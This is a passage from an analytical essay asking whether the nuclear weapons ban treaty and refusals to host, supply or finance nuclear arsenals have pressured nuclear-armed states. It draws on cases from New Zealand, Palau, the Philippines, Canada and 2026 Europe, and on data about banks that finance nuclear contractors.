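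The first step is the weakest, because no NATO member has joined the treaty. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed the members' first meeting in June 2022, as did Finland and Sweden, which were then applying to join NATO. Knox (2022), in *NATO and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, welcomed their attendance as positive engagement despite opposition from NATO's nuclear powers. But all six said they would not join the treaty.

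Support within allied countries has come mostly from people who do not make nuclear policy and cannot close an air base. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, 56 former heads of state and defence ministers from 20 NATO countries, Japan and South Korea published a letter in September 2020 calling on current leaders to join the treaty. In March 2024 Rome's city government joined an appeal to governments to do the same.

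NATO objects that this kind of pressure would fall unevenly. In its 2020 statement, it argued that the world would not be safer if states that challenge international rules had nuclear weapons and NATO did not. An alliance of democracies is probably easier to divide than Russia and Belarus, because its parliaments can vote on joining the treaty and its journalists can find out where the bombs are. The treaty's members apply the same rules to both sides, and at their 2023 meeting they raised the Russian weapons in Belarus along with the American ones in Europe. But the same rules would probably still put more pressure on NATO, which is one of the better arguments against relying on refusal alone.

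### Making companies and banks wary

Some nuclear-armed states depend on private contractors, which have shareholders, lenders and a public image. Campaigners hope a ban will make banks nervous about nuclear work, so that contractors find it less profitable or more embarrassing and fewer companies lobby for new weapons. Article 36 argued in 2013 that commercial interests contribute to some states' attachment to nuclear weapons. It noted that many of the investors were based outside the nuclear-armed states, including in Austria, Indonesia, Ireland and South Africa, which all later joined the treaty.

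Money is easier to replace than an air base, because one lender's euros are as good as another's. In the terms of the shortfall condition, S is enormous, and a few banks in Vienna or Dublin cannot reduce it below D. Refusal would create pressure only if lenders outside the treaty also decided that nuclear contractors were not worth the trouble. Legal uncertainty may help, because a cautious bank may refuse a loan when it is unsure the loan is legal, although a bolder bank may treat the uncertainty as permission.

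The weakest step in this argument is from banks withdrawing to the state coming under pressure, because a nuclear contractor's customer is a government, which can pay higher prices or advance the money itself. Article 36 acknowledged that taxpayers cover most of the cost of nuclear arsenals. It is also hard to tell how much of the banks' caution is due to the treaty, since Norway's sovereign wealth fund was already refusing to invest in nuclear weapon producers in 2014, three years before the treaty existed.

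### Stigma does not need a shortage

A country that refuses to help usually gives a public reason. If the reason is moral, others may repeat it, until owning nuclear weapons damages a government's reputation at home and abroad and officials find it harder to defend new warheads or nuclear threats. Campaigners call this stigma, and they hope to repeat what happened with chemical weapons. The campaign group Article 36 wrote in 2013 that only a pariah state would endorse chemical weapons, and that every party to the war in Syria had denied using them. Tony Blair, by contrast, said in 2007 that the NPT gave Britain the right to possess nuclear weapons. A ban would counter such claims with one rule for all countries.

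Article 36 drew on academic research on taboos, including Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945 and Richard Price's study of the stigma against chemical weapons. This research makes it plausible that disapproval restrains governments, but Tannenwald was explaining why a state does not use its bombs, and giving them up would be a much bigger step for that state.

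Refusing to help can stigmatize a nuclear-armed state even if it still gets all the help it needs, because help from other countries does not cancel a refuser's disapproval. If seven of the ten countries refuse a radar site, the state still has its three stations, but seven governments are also explaining in public why they said no. A country with no useful territory or industry can add to this stigma too, and Article 12 of the treaty requires every member to encourage other states to join.

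Most of the treaty's members gave up little by expressing disapproval, though, because they hosted no foreign bombs and had no contracts to cancel. An ally that gives up income or protection by refusing to help may impress voters in a nuclear-armed state more, so its refusal may carry more moral weight even if that state finds a substitute the next day.

The weakest step is the assumption that a nuclear-armed state cares what others think. A government that believes in nuclear deterrence, the idea that the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents attack, may accept a bad reputation to stay safe. In a 2020 statement, NATO's members said they "reject any attempt to delegitimise nuclear deterrence". The treaty's members have tried to weaken the belief itself. ICAN's *UN nuclear ban treaty countries strongly condemn the doctrine of nuclear deterrence* reports that they agreed to challenge it with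 scientific evidence about what nuclear weapons do and how deterrence could fail. This seems the right target, since stigma will not persuade someone who thinks the weapons prevent a world war.

### The possessors' objections

The nuclear-armed states argue that the treaty disarms no one and does harm. The *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States issued in October 2018, said that the TPNW "will not result in the elimination of a single weapon". It credited gradual steps with deep reductions in stockpiles. It also said the ban ignored the security problems that disarmament has to solve and was dividing the countries that would have to negotiate it.

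The Arms Control Association agrees that the treaty alone will not eliminate any weapons, but thinks it can strengthen the norm against using them. The large cuts that nuclear-armed states cite followed the end of the Cold War, and many governments turned to a ban because they thought progress on disarmament had stalled.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as progress under the NPT, which commits its members to negotiate "effective measures" towards disarmament. New Paradigms Forum's *Responding to the “Ban”*, which sets out the first Trump administration's case, argues that the United States has no duty to negotiate ineffective measures and may have a moral duty to oppose measures that make the world less stable. Beatrice Fihn, then head of ICAN, told the Associated Press that a ban cannot undermine the NPT because eliminating the weapons is the NPT's end goal.

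The nuclear-armed states have a stronger objection about inspections, though they overstate it. NATO says the treaty risks undermining the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not building bombs. ICAN's *NATO HQ steps up misinformation campaign against TPNW* replies that every member must have an inspection agreement with the agency and must keep any stricter agreement it already has. Article 3 does require this, but it does not make other members adopt the stricter inspections, which the five nuclear-weapon states want every country to adopt.

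NATO also complains that the treaty has no clear way to verify disarmament. Article 36 had recommended leaving those details until later, because the nuclear-armed states would want a say in them and other countries could use disputes over them as an excuse not to join. The treaty lets its members appoint an authority to negotiate and check an elimination plan. Putting off the details was a sensible way to get a treaty quickly, but it means a nuclear-armed state can't know in advance how anyone would check that its rivals had disarmed too.

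Some of the possessors' statements reflect a worry that the treaty could contribute to customary international law, which can bind countries that never signed a treaty. Customary law arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and a state that objects consistently while a rule is forming can usually escape that rule. TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty* quotes the three governments as saying in July 2017 that they did not intend ever to become party to the treaty, and NATO has twice denied that the treaty contributes to customary law.

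Chatham House (2021), a London research institute, thinks it unlikely that the TPNW could create such a rule. It adds that NATO's statements seldom go into such legal detail, which suggests that the possibility greatly concerned the allies. Objecting has very little downside, though, so a government might do it as a precaution against even a remote legal risk.

### What would show that stigma had worked?

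The influence of stigma is hard to detect because governments rarely admit that they gave in to disapproval. The best evidence would be a major concession, such as cancelling a warhead or sending an ally's bombs home, along with internal papers in which officials worried about how the weapons looked to others. Without such papers, researchers could compare countries. If contractors lost lenders faster in countries that had joined the treaty than in similar countries that had not, and the gap opened only after the treaty was adopted in 2017, the treaty would be a likely cause.

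A change in what governments say would be weaker evidence but easier to find. Governments accused of using chemical weapons deny it, whereas NATO openly calls itself a nuclear alliance and Poland's president has publicly asked for American nuclear weapons. In April 2026, NATO's members still described the NPT as an essential cornerstone of disarmament (German Federal Foreign Office, *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference*, 2026). If they began to avoid the subject of their own nuclear weapons, they might be embarrassed, but they could still keep the weapons.

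In his doctoral thesis in law, *Assessing the Theoretical and Practical Impact of the Treaty on the Prohibition*, Evans (2021) concluded that the treaty could contribute significantly to disarmament law but had so far had limited practical impact. He finished the thesis eight months after the treaty came into force, and thought the treaty might need time to mature before anyone could judge its value.

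The treaty's new members are weak evidence of stigma in the nuclear-armed states, and those states' protests are slightly better evidence. Fihn interpreted the American letter of 2020 as a sign of "increasing nervousness, and maybe straightforward panic". Officials who are nervous about a treaty presumably expect it to harm their interests. The evidence would be stronger if the American officials had changed a nuclear policy to avoid that harm, instead of asking other countries to leave the treaty.

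## Has refusing to host nuclear weapons changed what their owners did?

Hosting is a good test of whether refusal works, because bombs and warships have to be somewhere, and outsiders can often find out when they move. Since the 1960s a handful of countries have refused nuclear weapons or had them removed. The owners mostly moved their ships or warheads and kept their arsenals. All of these refusals came before the TPNW, so the treaty cannot have caused them. Several European governments are now opening their territory to nuclear weapons.

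### New Zealand turns away a destroyer

David Lange's Labour Party won New Zealand's 1984 election on a promise to make the country a nuclear-weapon-free zone. According to Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, many and perhaps most New Zealanders wanted this and also wanted to stay in ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty with Australia and the United States. Lange would admit a warship only with an assurance that it was not nuclear-powered and carried no nuclear weapons. The Americans could not give one, because their policy was never to disclose what a ship had on board.

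According to *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, a page on the government history site NZHistory, the United States asked in late 1984 to send the Buchanan, a destroyer dating from 1962 that was unlikely to be carrying nuclear weapons. Officials thought it might get in without a political row. Lange hoped the United States would offer a less ambiguous ship, but it didn't, and his government refused the request on 4 February 1985.

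The United States lost some port calls and a partner in three-way exercises, but nothing its nuclear forces depended on. It had no warheads stationed in New Zealand, and its ships could still use Australian ports. In the 1980s, *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific* listed communications and intelligence stations in Australia that served American nuclear forces. Its publisher, the Heritage Foundation, is a conservative American think tank that opposed Lange's policy. All of the stations stayed open. In terms of the shortfall condition, New Zealand had withdrawn much less than the spare supply.

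The United States nevertheless retaliated within days, cutting its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand and downgrading diplomatic contacts. In June 1986 the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that American defence cooperation with Australia would continue. According to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, the United States formally suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand on 17 September 1986, calling the country "a friend, but not an ally".

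Trade worried Lange more. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *New Zealand Warns U.S. of Peril to ANZUS Ties* that New Zealand would be "absolutely vulnerable" if it lost its export markets. Trade curbs were under discussion in the United States at the time, but the Reagan administration never imposed them. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, a historical essay, finds that American officials did not want to punish New Zealand too harshly. New Zealand also stayed in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, so the break in intelligence ties was only partial.

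The United States punished New Zealand, an ally, over a ship that probably carried no nuclear weapons. The International Churchill Society explains that there were similar demands in Australia, Japan and some NATO countries, so the United States could not give way to New Zealand without endangering its other alliances. American officials apparently thought New Zealand's refusal would do no harm unless many other allies followed. Denmark soon gave them some reason to worry. In April 1988 its parliament voted to have the government tell every visiting warship that Denmark did not admit nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain objected, the prime minister called an election over the issue, and the next government settled for softer wording.

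New Zealand made its policy law in 1987, allowing the prime minister to admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons. The prime minister can rely on New Zealand's own assessment, so the ship's captain doesn't have to say whether it carries any. The test became much easier to pass after September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons off American surface ships. Bush was responding to the collapse of Soviet power, and New Zealand's ban had little to do with his decision. An American destroyer finally visited in 2016.

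According to the International Churchill Society, the suspension of the guarantee caused little public stir in New Zealand because the country's main security worry, instability in Southeast Asia, had passed. A country with a hostile neighbour would have found the same penalty much harder to accept.

### Palau votes until the answer is yes

Palau, a group of Pacific islands with about 15,000 people, was a United Nations trust territory administered by the United States when its voters approved a nuclear-free constitution. The constitution took effect in 1981 and banned the use, testing, storage and disposal of nuclear weapons there unless three-quarters of voters agreed in a referendum. American officials wanted military access to the islands, partly in case the United States lost its bases in the Philippines.

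The United States pressed Palau by offering it a Compact of Free Association. Palau would become self-governing and receive hundreds of millions of dollars, and the United States would gain military rights, including the right to bring in nuclear-capable ships and aircraft without disclosing what they carried. Palauans voted on the compact seven times between 1983 and 1990. Each time, between 61 and 73 per cent voted in favour, short of the three-quarters that Palau's supreme court had ruled was necessary.

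In 1987 the Palauan government ran short of money and sent hundreds of employees home. Opponents of the compact dropped a lawsuit after other Palauans threatened them. In 1992 voters amended the constitution so that a simple majority could approve the compact, and in 1993 they approved it with 68 per cent of the vote. Palau became independent in October 1994.

Under the compact, Palau gave up its control over visits but kept its ban on storage, since the United States promises not to use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons there. The refusal had held for more than a decade, during which the American navy used other ports. But Palau relied on the United States for most of its public revenue, and supporters of access needed to win only one of its referendums.

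### The Philippine Senate rejects a base treaty

The United States ran two of its largest overseas bases in the Philippines, Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay. The 1987 Philippine constitution adopted a policy of freedom from nuclear weapons, qualified by the words "consistent with the national interest". It also banned foreign bases after 1991 unless the Senate approved a new treaty.

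The Philippine and US governments negotiated a treaty that would have kept the Subic Bay base open for another ten years, for about $203 million a year. On 16 September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected it by 12 votes to 11, leaving it five short of the 16 votes it needed to pass. The senators who voted no objected to the payment, to nuclear weapons, and to a foreign military presence that had begun with American colonial rule.

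The United States lost far more from this refusal than from New Zealand's. It lost a major ship-repair yard and supply depot, and its last forces left Subic Bay in November 1992. It had already given up Clark, which Mount Pinatubo had buried in ash in June 1991. The navy moved its repair and supply work to Singapore, Japan and Guam. Singapore had agreed to wider American use of its facilities in 1990, so one substitute was in place before the vote.

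American military aid to the Philippines fell sharply, but the two countries' 1951 defence treaty stayed in force. American troops returned under agreements signed in 1998 and 2014, and they now have access to nine Philippine bases.

It is hard to say how the Philippine Senate's vote affected nuclear deployments. Eleven days later Bush announced the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons from all American surface ships, so the ships at Subic Bay would have lost any they carried even if the Senate had voted yes.

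### Canada sends the warheads back slowly

Canada is a clearer case of a host giving up weapons it already had. From 1963 to 1984, Canadian forces had American nuclear warheads for anti-aircraft missiles and some of their aircraft, though the warheads stayed in American custody.

An earlier attempt to refuse had failed. John Diefenbaker's government bought the Bomarc anti-aircraft missile and then hesitated to accept its nuclear warheads. In January 1963 the US State Department publicly contradicted his account of the negotiations, and his government fell within a week. The US statement was not the only cause, since his cabinet was already split over the warheads. Lester Pearson won the election that followed and accepted the warheads.

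Pierre Trudeau's government gradually removed nuclear weapons from Canada's forces. Canada's strike aircraft in Europe gave up their nuclear role by 1972, and Canada retired its Bomarc missiles the same year. The last warheads, for rockets that fighters would have fired at Soviet bombers, left in 1984 as Canada replaced those fighters. The United States did not suspend any of its obligations to Canada, which stayed in NATO and in the joint air defence of North America.

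Several things probably made this tolerable to the Americans. The weapons were ageing, and bombers were no longer the main Soviet threat. Canada didn't demand that anyone reveal what a ship was carrying, and it kept helping in other ways. In 1983 it agreed to let the United States test unarmed cruise missiles over its territory, and the first flight took place a few months before the last warheads left.

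The United States removed its bombs from Greece in much the same way in 2001, when the Greek air force was retiring the aircraft assigned to carry them. But Greece still keeps aircraft for a reserve nuclear role, and in 2026 it joined a French scheme that could bring nuclear-capable aircraft to its territory for short periods.

### What nuclear-weapon-free zones forbid

Some countries have refused together, through five regional treaties that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America and the Caribbean (1967), the South Pacific (1985), Southeast Asia (1995), Africa (1996) and Central Asia (2006). Members must not make nuclear weapons or allow anyone to station them on their territory. In the South Pacific treaty, stationing includes storing, installing and deploying weapons, and moving them over land or inland waters.

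The treaties are much looser about transit. The Latin American treaty doesn't mention it, and its negotiators left the decision to each government. The four later ones let each member decide whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit or pass through. New Zealand and Australia could therefore both join the South Pacific zone, although New Zealand turned American warships away and Australia admitted them.

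Each zone also has a protocol in which the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. All five have ratified the Latin American protocol. For more than two decades none of them signed the Southeast Asian one, partly because that zone includes its members' exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and contain busy shipping routes. The nuclear-weapon states have been more willing to respect a zone that does not restrict where their navies go. When the United States signed the African protocols in 1996, it made clear that it did not consider its base on Diego Garcia, an island inside the zone's map, to be covered.

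About a hundred countries belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, but their refusal to host has not left nuclear-armed states short of places to station weapons. Most members were not hosting foreign nuclear weapons when they joined, and the nuclear-armed states had other places to put them. The zones may still have prevented later stationing, but this is hard to establish because there is no record of requests that were never made.

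### Has the TPNW ended any hosting?

The TPNW is not known to have changed any country's hosting of nuclear weapons. The refusals and withdrawals described above all happened before negotiators adopted the treaty in 2017. No host country has joined since, so no government has had to use the treaty's procedure for removing foreign weapons. The five NATO countries that stored American bombs in 2017 still do.

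Countries' earlier decisions to refuse foreign nuclear weapons seem to have influenced whether they joined the TPNW, rather than the reverse. New Zealand, Palau and the Philippines had all decided against foreign nuclear weapons domestically before they joined, so joining required little more of them. The treaty does make it harder for a later government to reverse that decision. That could be valuable one day, but there is no public evidence that any of the 75 States Parties has been asked to host nuclear weapons since joining.

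### The American and Russian sites in Europe

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor estimates that 100 to 120 American B61 bombs are at six air bases in five European countries:

| Air base | Country | Estimated bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 |
| Incirlik | Türkiye | 20–30 |

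The bombs stay in underground vaults under American guard. In a war the American president would have to release them before allied pilots could drop them. The newest version, the B61-12, can explode with the force of 300 to 50,000 tons of TNT. The hosts are upgrading the vaults and communications at the bases, which suggests they expect the bombs to stay for years.

The United Kingdom may have become a host again. The United States withdrew its nuclear bombs from Lakenheath air base in about 2008 and is now upgrading the base for their return. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports indications that new bombs may already be there, though the security work is unfinished. In 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft able to carry American bombs. As recently as December 2021, NATO's secretary general said the alliance had no plans to station nuclear weapons in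 any additional countries.

Belarus has moved the furthest toward hosting. It gave up the last of its inherited Soviet warheads in 1996, and its constitution set the aim of becoming a nuclear-free zone. A referendum in February 2022, which most Western governments called a sham, removed that aim. In late 2023 Russia and Belarus said that the delivery of Russian tactical nuclear weapons was complete. A year later President Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have "dozens" of them, which outside researchers have not been able to confirm. Satellite images show new security features at a depot at Asipovichy, the most likely storage site, and in 2025 Russia sent Belarus its Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads. Russian officials say any warheads remain under Russian control, as the American bombs in NATO countries remain under American control.

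### Finland, Lithuania and the French offer

Finland's parliament voted by 125 to 61 on 17 June 2026 to lift its Cold War-era ban on nuclear weapons. The change allows Finland to receive and transport the weapons as part of allied operations (DeCamp, 2026, *Russia Says Finland's Lift of Its Ban on Nuclear Weapons Requires a Response*). It took effect on 1 July. The government argued that a total ban did not suit a member of NATO, which Finland had joined in 2023.

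Lithuania's ban is harder to remove because it is in the constitution, where Article 137 prohibits weapons of mass destruction and foreign military bases. Tastan Sevinc (2026), in *Lithuanian lawmakers move to lift constitutional ban on nuclear weapons deployment*, reports that 50 members of parliament proposed the repeal on 3 July. The repeal needs at least 94 of the parliament's 141 votes twice, at least three months apart. It passed its first vote on 6 October by 106 to 18, with six abstentions, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania takes 1st step to lift nuclear weapons ban amid Russian threat*, and the speaker expected the second vote on 12 January 2027.

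Neither country plans to host nuclear weapons in peacetime. President Gitanas Nausėda's reasons were partly about the alliance. He said it would be regrettable if Lithuania became NATO's "weak link" or a grey zone, and he cited Finland's decision as an example (*Lituania schimbă Constituția pe fondul tensiunilor de securitate*, 2026). Finland's acceptance gave Lithuania a reason to follow, whereas campaigners for the TPNW had hoped that one ally's refusal would make its neighbours question their own hosting.

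France has meanwhile offered a less demanding form of hosting. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron launched an initiative he calls "forward deterrence", which provides for consultation, joint exercises and temporary deployments of French nuclear-capable aircraft in partner countries. Only the French president can decide to use the weapons. Finland became the tenth partner on 14 September (The Straits Times' *Finland joins France's nuclear deterrent initiative* (2026)). Mediafax's *Colaborare Franța-Finlanda în domeniul nuclear* lists the others as Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Estonia was in talks about joining, according to Großwald's *Finland Joins France's Nuclear-Deterrence Initiative as the Tenth Partner* (2026).

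Partners take on few obligations. Qazinform's *Finland joins France's push to strengthen Europe's nuclear deterrence* reports that they decide how far to take part and pay nothing towards the French arsenal. They also get no promise of French protection. Joining therefore doesn't commit a country to hosting anything, and Finland and Norway both rule out stationing in peacetime. But the cooperation already includes joint training. On 20 and 21 October French jets flew a simulated nuclear mission with British fighters, according to EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026).

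The United States may also be looking for more hosts. In June the Financial Times reported that American officials were open to basing nuclear-capable aircraft in more NATO countries, and that Poland and some Baltic states were interested. Reuters could not confirm this (Fakti, *Nuclear deterrence! US discusses deployment of nuclear forces in additional NATO countries*). An unnamed source told the Financial Times that no agreement was imminent (Höller 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*). Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were in talks about a larger role in NATO's nuclear deterrence (ABC News 2026, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*).

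### Russia threatens the new hosts

New Zealand lost its security guarantee by refusing American ships. Countries now opening their territory to nuclear weapons face threats from Russia. Before Finland changed its law, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov warned that deploying nuclear weapons there would threaten Russia and that Russia would respond. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, promised "proportionate" countermeasures to any nuclear weapons on Russia's borders, whether in Finland or Poland (VietNamNet's *Nước láng giềng của Nga mở cửa cho vũ khí hạt nhân*).

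Russia threatened Lithuania more bluntly. In September Peskov said Russian nuclear forces would target any nuclear weapons there that threatened Russia. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, replied that his country was already a Russian target (Mediafax's *Lituania va elimina interdicția privind armele nucleare pe teritoriul său*). Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said Lithuania could vanish from the map.

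None of this has stopped either country so far. Finland joined the French initiative 11 weeks after Russia said Finland's new law required a response. In Lithuania, 99 members of parliament backed the repeal in a preliminary vote on 22 September, and 106 backed it two weeks later. Votes against it also rose, from 13 to 18, because more members took part, so the larger majority isn't a sign of growing defiance.

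Russia may have had more influence on how far these governments went, since promising not to host nuclear weapons in peacetime lowers the risk of becoming a target before a war starts. But the promise may also be aimed at Finnish and Lithuanian voters, or reflect that nobody has offered either country weapons to host permanently. It isn't clear from the public statements which explanation is right.

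### How many countries would have to refuse?

At the upper end of the estimates, the Netherlands hosts 15 of the 120 American bombs kept at six bases. If it stopped hosting them, the other five bases could absorb them by taking three more each. If Belgium and Germany refused too, the two Italian bases and Incirlik would have to take 45, or 15 more each. Independent estimates from 2005 put far more bombs at those three bases than they would hold after the move, so they would probably have enough space.

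The United States could not replace the allies' participation so easily. Dutch, Belgian and German crews train to deliver the bombs, and their governments share political responsibility for them. If one of these governments withdrew, the mission would lose that country's aircraft, pilots and public approval. That would weaken the claim that the whole alliance supports nuclear deterrence, even if every bomb stayed in Europe.

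Refusal would remove all the American bombs from Europe only if all five hosts refused and no other country agreed to replace them. More countries have become open to hosting since 2022. Poland has asked for the bombs, and Estonia's foreign minister said in early 2026 that his country would not rule out hosting another country's nuclear weapons. Even if every country refused, the United States could keep the bombs at home and rely on its submarines, long-range missiles and bombers. It would lose a way of reassuring its allies, and perhaps some military flexibility.

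Owners have made much larger withdrawals without any host forcing them to. The United States had about 7,000 nuclear warheads in Europe in the early 1970s and withdrew most of them after the Cold War, when its leaders no longer thought them necessary. Hosts that refused during those years were often seeking withdrawals that owners were already inclined to make, so it is difficult to know how much effect their refusals had.

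A larger loss hasn't always brought harsher retaliation. The United States suspended its alliance obligations to New Zealand over a port call, but kept its defence treaty with the Philippines after losing a major naval base there. One explanation is that New Zealand's rule challenged the secrecy the navy insisted on in every port, whereas the Philippine vote ended a single lease. This is a guess, because there are so few cases. The Philippine vote also came as the Cold War was ending, when the United States had less reason to punish one ally to deter others.

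The historical record may also understate what refusal can achieve. Nuclear-armed states fight hardest to keep the sites they can't replace, so the refusals that succeed tend to be the ones that matter least to them. No country has yet expelled nuclear weapons that their owner badly wanted to keep there and had nowhere else to put, so past cases are little help in judging how much leverage such a country would have.

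## Has the treaty reduced the money and materials that reach nuclear arsenals?

A government decides for itself whether to host another country's bombs, but it has less direct control over the money and parts behind nuclear weapons, which pass mostly through private companies. The number of financial institutions backing nuclear contractors fell for a few years after the treaty came into force, then rose again in the latest count. Almost none of these institutions, and none of the main contractors, are headquartered in a country that has joined the treaty.

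### Counting the financiers

The best data on the money come from *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports by ICAN and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. Both groups want investors to abandon nuclear contractors, which could affect what they choose to count, but they take their numbers from annual reports, company registers and commercial databases.

The 2026 edition of *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder) profiles 25 companies. To be included, a company must receive funding from private financial institutions and do work specific to nuclear weapons, such as building warheads or the missiles designed to carry them. Building nuclear-armed submarines has also counted since the 2023 edition. The 25 companies work on the American, British, French, Indian and Chinese arsenals. The report leaves out companies that work on the Russian, Israeli, Pakistani and North Korean arsenals because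 they are state-owned or because too little public information exists about them.

A bank counts if it lent to one of these companies, or underwrote its shares or bonds, between January 2023 and September 2025. Underwriting means helping a company sell new shares or bonds, usually by promising to buy any left over. Older loans count if they were still running in October 2024. An investor counts if it owned at least 0.5 per cent of a company's shares or bonds at the latest filing, usually June 2025. Government money does not count.

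On this basis 205 institutions held shares or bonds and 125 lent or underwrote. Some did both, so the total is 301. The previous edition had found 260, and the one before that 287. According to Norwegian People's Aid, which wrote before the 2026 count came out, the number had fallen every year since the treaty came into force in 2021. (PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb 2026* (2026), the web page announcing the new edition, gives the previous count as 206, which looks like 260 with two digits swapped.)

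The number of institutions holding the shares and bonds fell from 287 to 260, but the value of those holdings rose from $477 billion to $514 billion. In *Nuclear Risk*, a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Samuel called the fall an "exodus of capital" and a sign that nuclear weapons were becoming toxic assets, but the number of institutions had risen a year after the second count.

Muñoz and Snyder's totals for four years of data, in billions of dollars, are:

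| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 454 | 471 | 508 | 697 |
| Bonds held | 7 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Loans | 180 | 222 | 205 | 208 |
| Underwriting | 105 | 55 | 65 | 92 |

Holdings of shares and bonds grew 54 per cent, from $461 billion to $709 billion. Loans and underwriting grew 5 per cent, from $286 billion to $300 billion, which is less than inflation. Lending and underwriting matter more here because they bring new money into a company, whereas most share purchases only pay the previous owner. The new money reaching the contractors has therefore been roughly flat, rather than falling sharply as Samuel thought or growing as fast as the shareholdings.

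Even these figures would be slow to show a change in bankers' attitudes, because each edition covers nearly three years of deals. The last two editions overlap by 20 months, so a loan made in 2023 appears in both.

### What the totals cannot separate

Much of the $196 billion increase between the last two editions probably came from rising share prices, since defence shares climbed steeply as governments rearmed. If a fund owns a million shares in a missile maker and the price rises from $100 to $140, its holding grows from $100 million to $140 million without its buying anything. Some investors did buy more. The holdings of a London fund, Children's Investment Fund Management, went from $4.3 billion to $16.3 billion in a year, which is hard to explain by price rises alone.

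Divestment would barely affect this total, because when an ethical fund sells its shares, another investor buys them. The total would fall only if enough investors refused to buy that the share price dropped, or if the shares went to buyers whose holdings are below the 0.5 per cent threshold.

Changes to the list of companies also affect the count. Jacobs Solutions, an American engineering company, left the list after it spun off the business that helped to run the Nevada nuclear test site. Amentum, which took over that business and became publicly traded in September 2024, joined the list. BWX Technologies also joined, partly because the researchers could not get its financial data in time for the previous edition. Some of the 41 additional institutions may have already had money in the nuclear industry and been added because they invest in these two companies.

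A single deal can have the same effect. Seven American lenders and investment firms appear in the 2026 list with exactly $400 million each, which suggests they shared one loan. If so, one borrower's decision could add up to seven names to the list, and those names will disappear when the loan falls outside the period the list covers.

Boeing also makes airliners, and Rolls-Royce makes engines for them. Muñoz and Snyder don't claim that all the money goes to nuclear work. They argue that financing a company supports everything it does, and that even a loan earmarked for something harmless frees other money for weapons. This is true, but it means the $709 billion reflects how much investors think these companies are worth as a whole, including their airliner business. By comparison, the nuclear-armed states spent a little over $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024.

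Some of the nuclear work needs hardly any private capital. BWX Technologies leads the joint venture that runs the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles its warheads, but the American government owns the plant and pays for the work there. Honeywell has outstanding nuclear contracts with a potential value of at least $75 billion. If a bank refuses to lend to either company, the government, their biggest nuclear customer, could supply the money itself.

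### Three institutions out of 301

The 301 institutions come from 23 countries, of which only South Africa has joined the treaty. Three of the institutions are South African. PSG Konsult held $62 million in shares or bonds, Truffle Asset Management held $49 million, and Standard Bank provided $74 million in loans or underwriting. Together that is $185 million out of about $1,009 billion, or roughly 0.02%.

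The treaty binds only its members, so its financing rules could directly remove at most about those two cents, and they might not remove even that. Norwegian People's Aid holds that an ordinary purchase of shares does not breach the ban on assistance, and consistent with that view, it found South Africa fully compliant in 2025.

The treaty probably reaches somewhat more investors legally than the three named. Muñoz and Snyder leave out investors below the 0.5 per cent threshold and list each institution under its parent company's country. An American company's fund in Dublin therefore counts as American, although Ireland has joined the treaty and is home to thousands of foreign-managed investment funds. Ireland's 2019 act applies to anyone in the country, so if Irish prosecutors ever treated a large shareholding as assistance, they could act against funds that the list counts as American.

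Membership may make a difference, but the evidence is weak. In 2013, Article 36 noted investors in four countries that later joined the treaty, and only South Africa still has institutions on the list. The 2013 figures may have covered different companies and used a different threshold, and the investors may have left before the treaty existed.

The ten largest investors, all American, British or Canadian, hold 67 per cent of the shares and bonds. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street hold 39 per cent, largely through index funds. Excluding nuclear contractors would require these managers to change the funds they sell, or their customers to choose different ones.

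### Exclusion policies

Many institutions outside the treaty do refuse to invest in nuclear weapon producers. Altiorem, an online library of research on sustainable finance, summarises another report in the *Don't Bank on the Bomb* series, which examines 109 institutions with public policies against such investment. Fifty-five exclude every producer and every kind of nuclear weapons work across all their products, and the researchers found no remaining investments. The other 54 have policies with gaps. Some exclude a company only if nuclear work brings in more than a certain share of its revenue, some make exceptions for certain countries, and some apply the policy only to funds whose managers pick the shares.

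The number of institutions with some kind of policy rose from 35 in 2014 to over 100 after the treaty took force. The treaty may have helped, but the growth began before negotiators drafted it, and ethical investing of all kinds was spreading in those years. The institutions with full exclusions include some in the United States and the United Kingdom, where the treaty has no legal force. They were probably responding more to stigma or customer demand than to law.

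Muñoz and Snyder found several banks that instead cite the NPT to justify investing in companies that work on NATO members' arsenals. The NPT recognises the American, British and French arsenals, so these banks can claim that their investments are consistent with international law. The TPNW cannot easily weaken that claim while the banks' own governments reject it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made military investment more respectable in Europe, and arms companies and ministers pressed investors to support it. Many institutions kept their policies, but several relaxed them:

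| Institution | Change |
|---|---|
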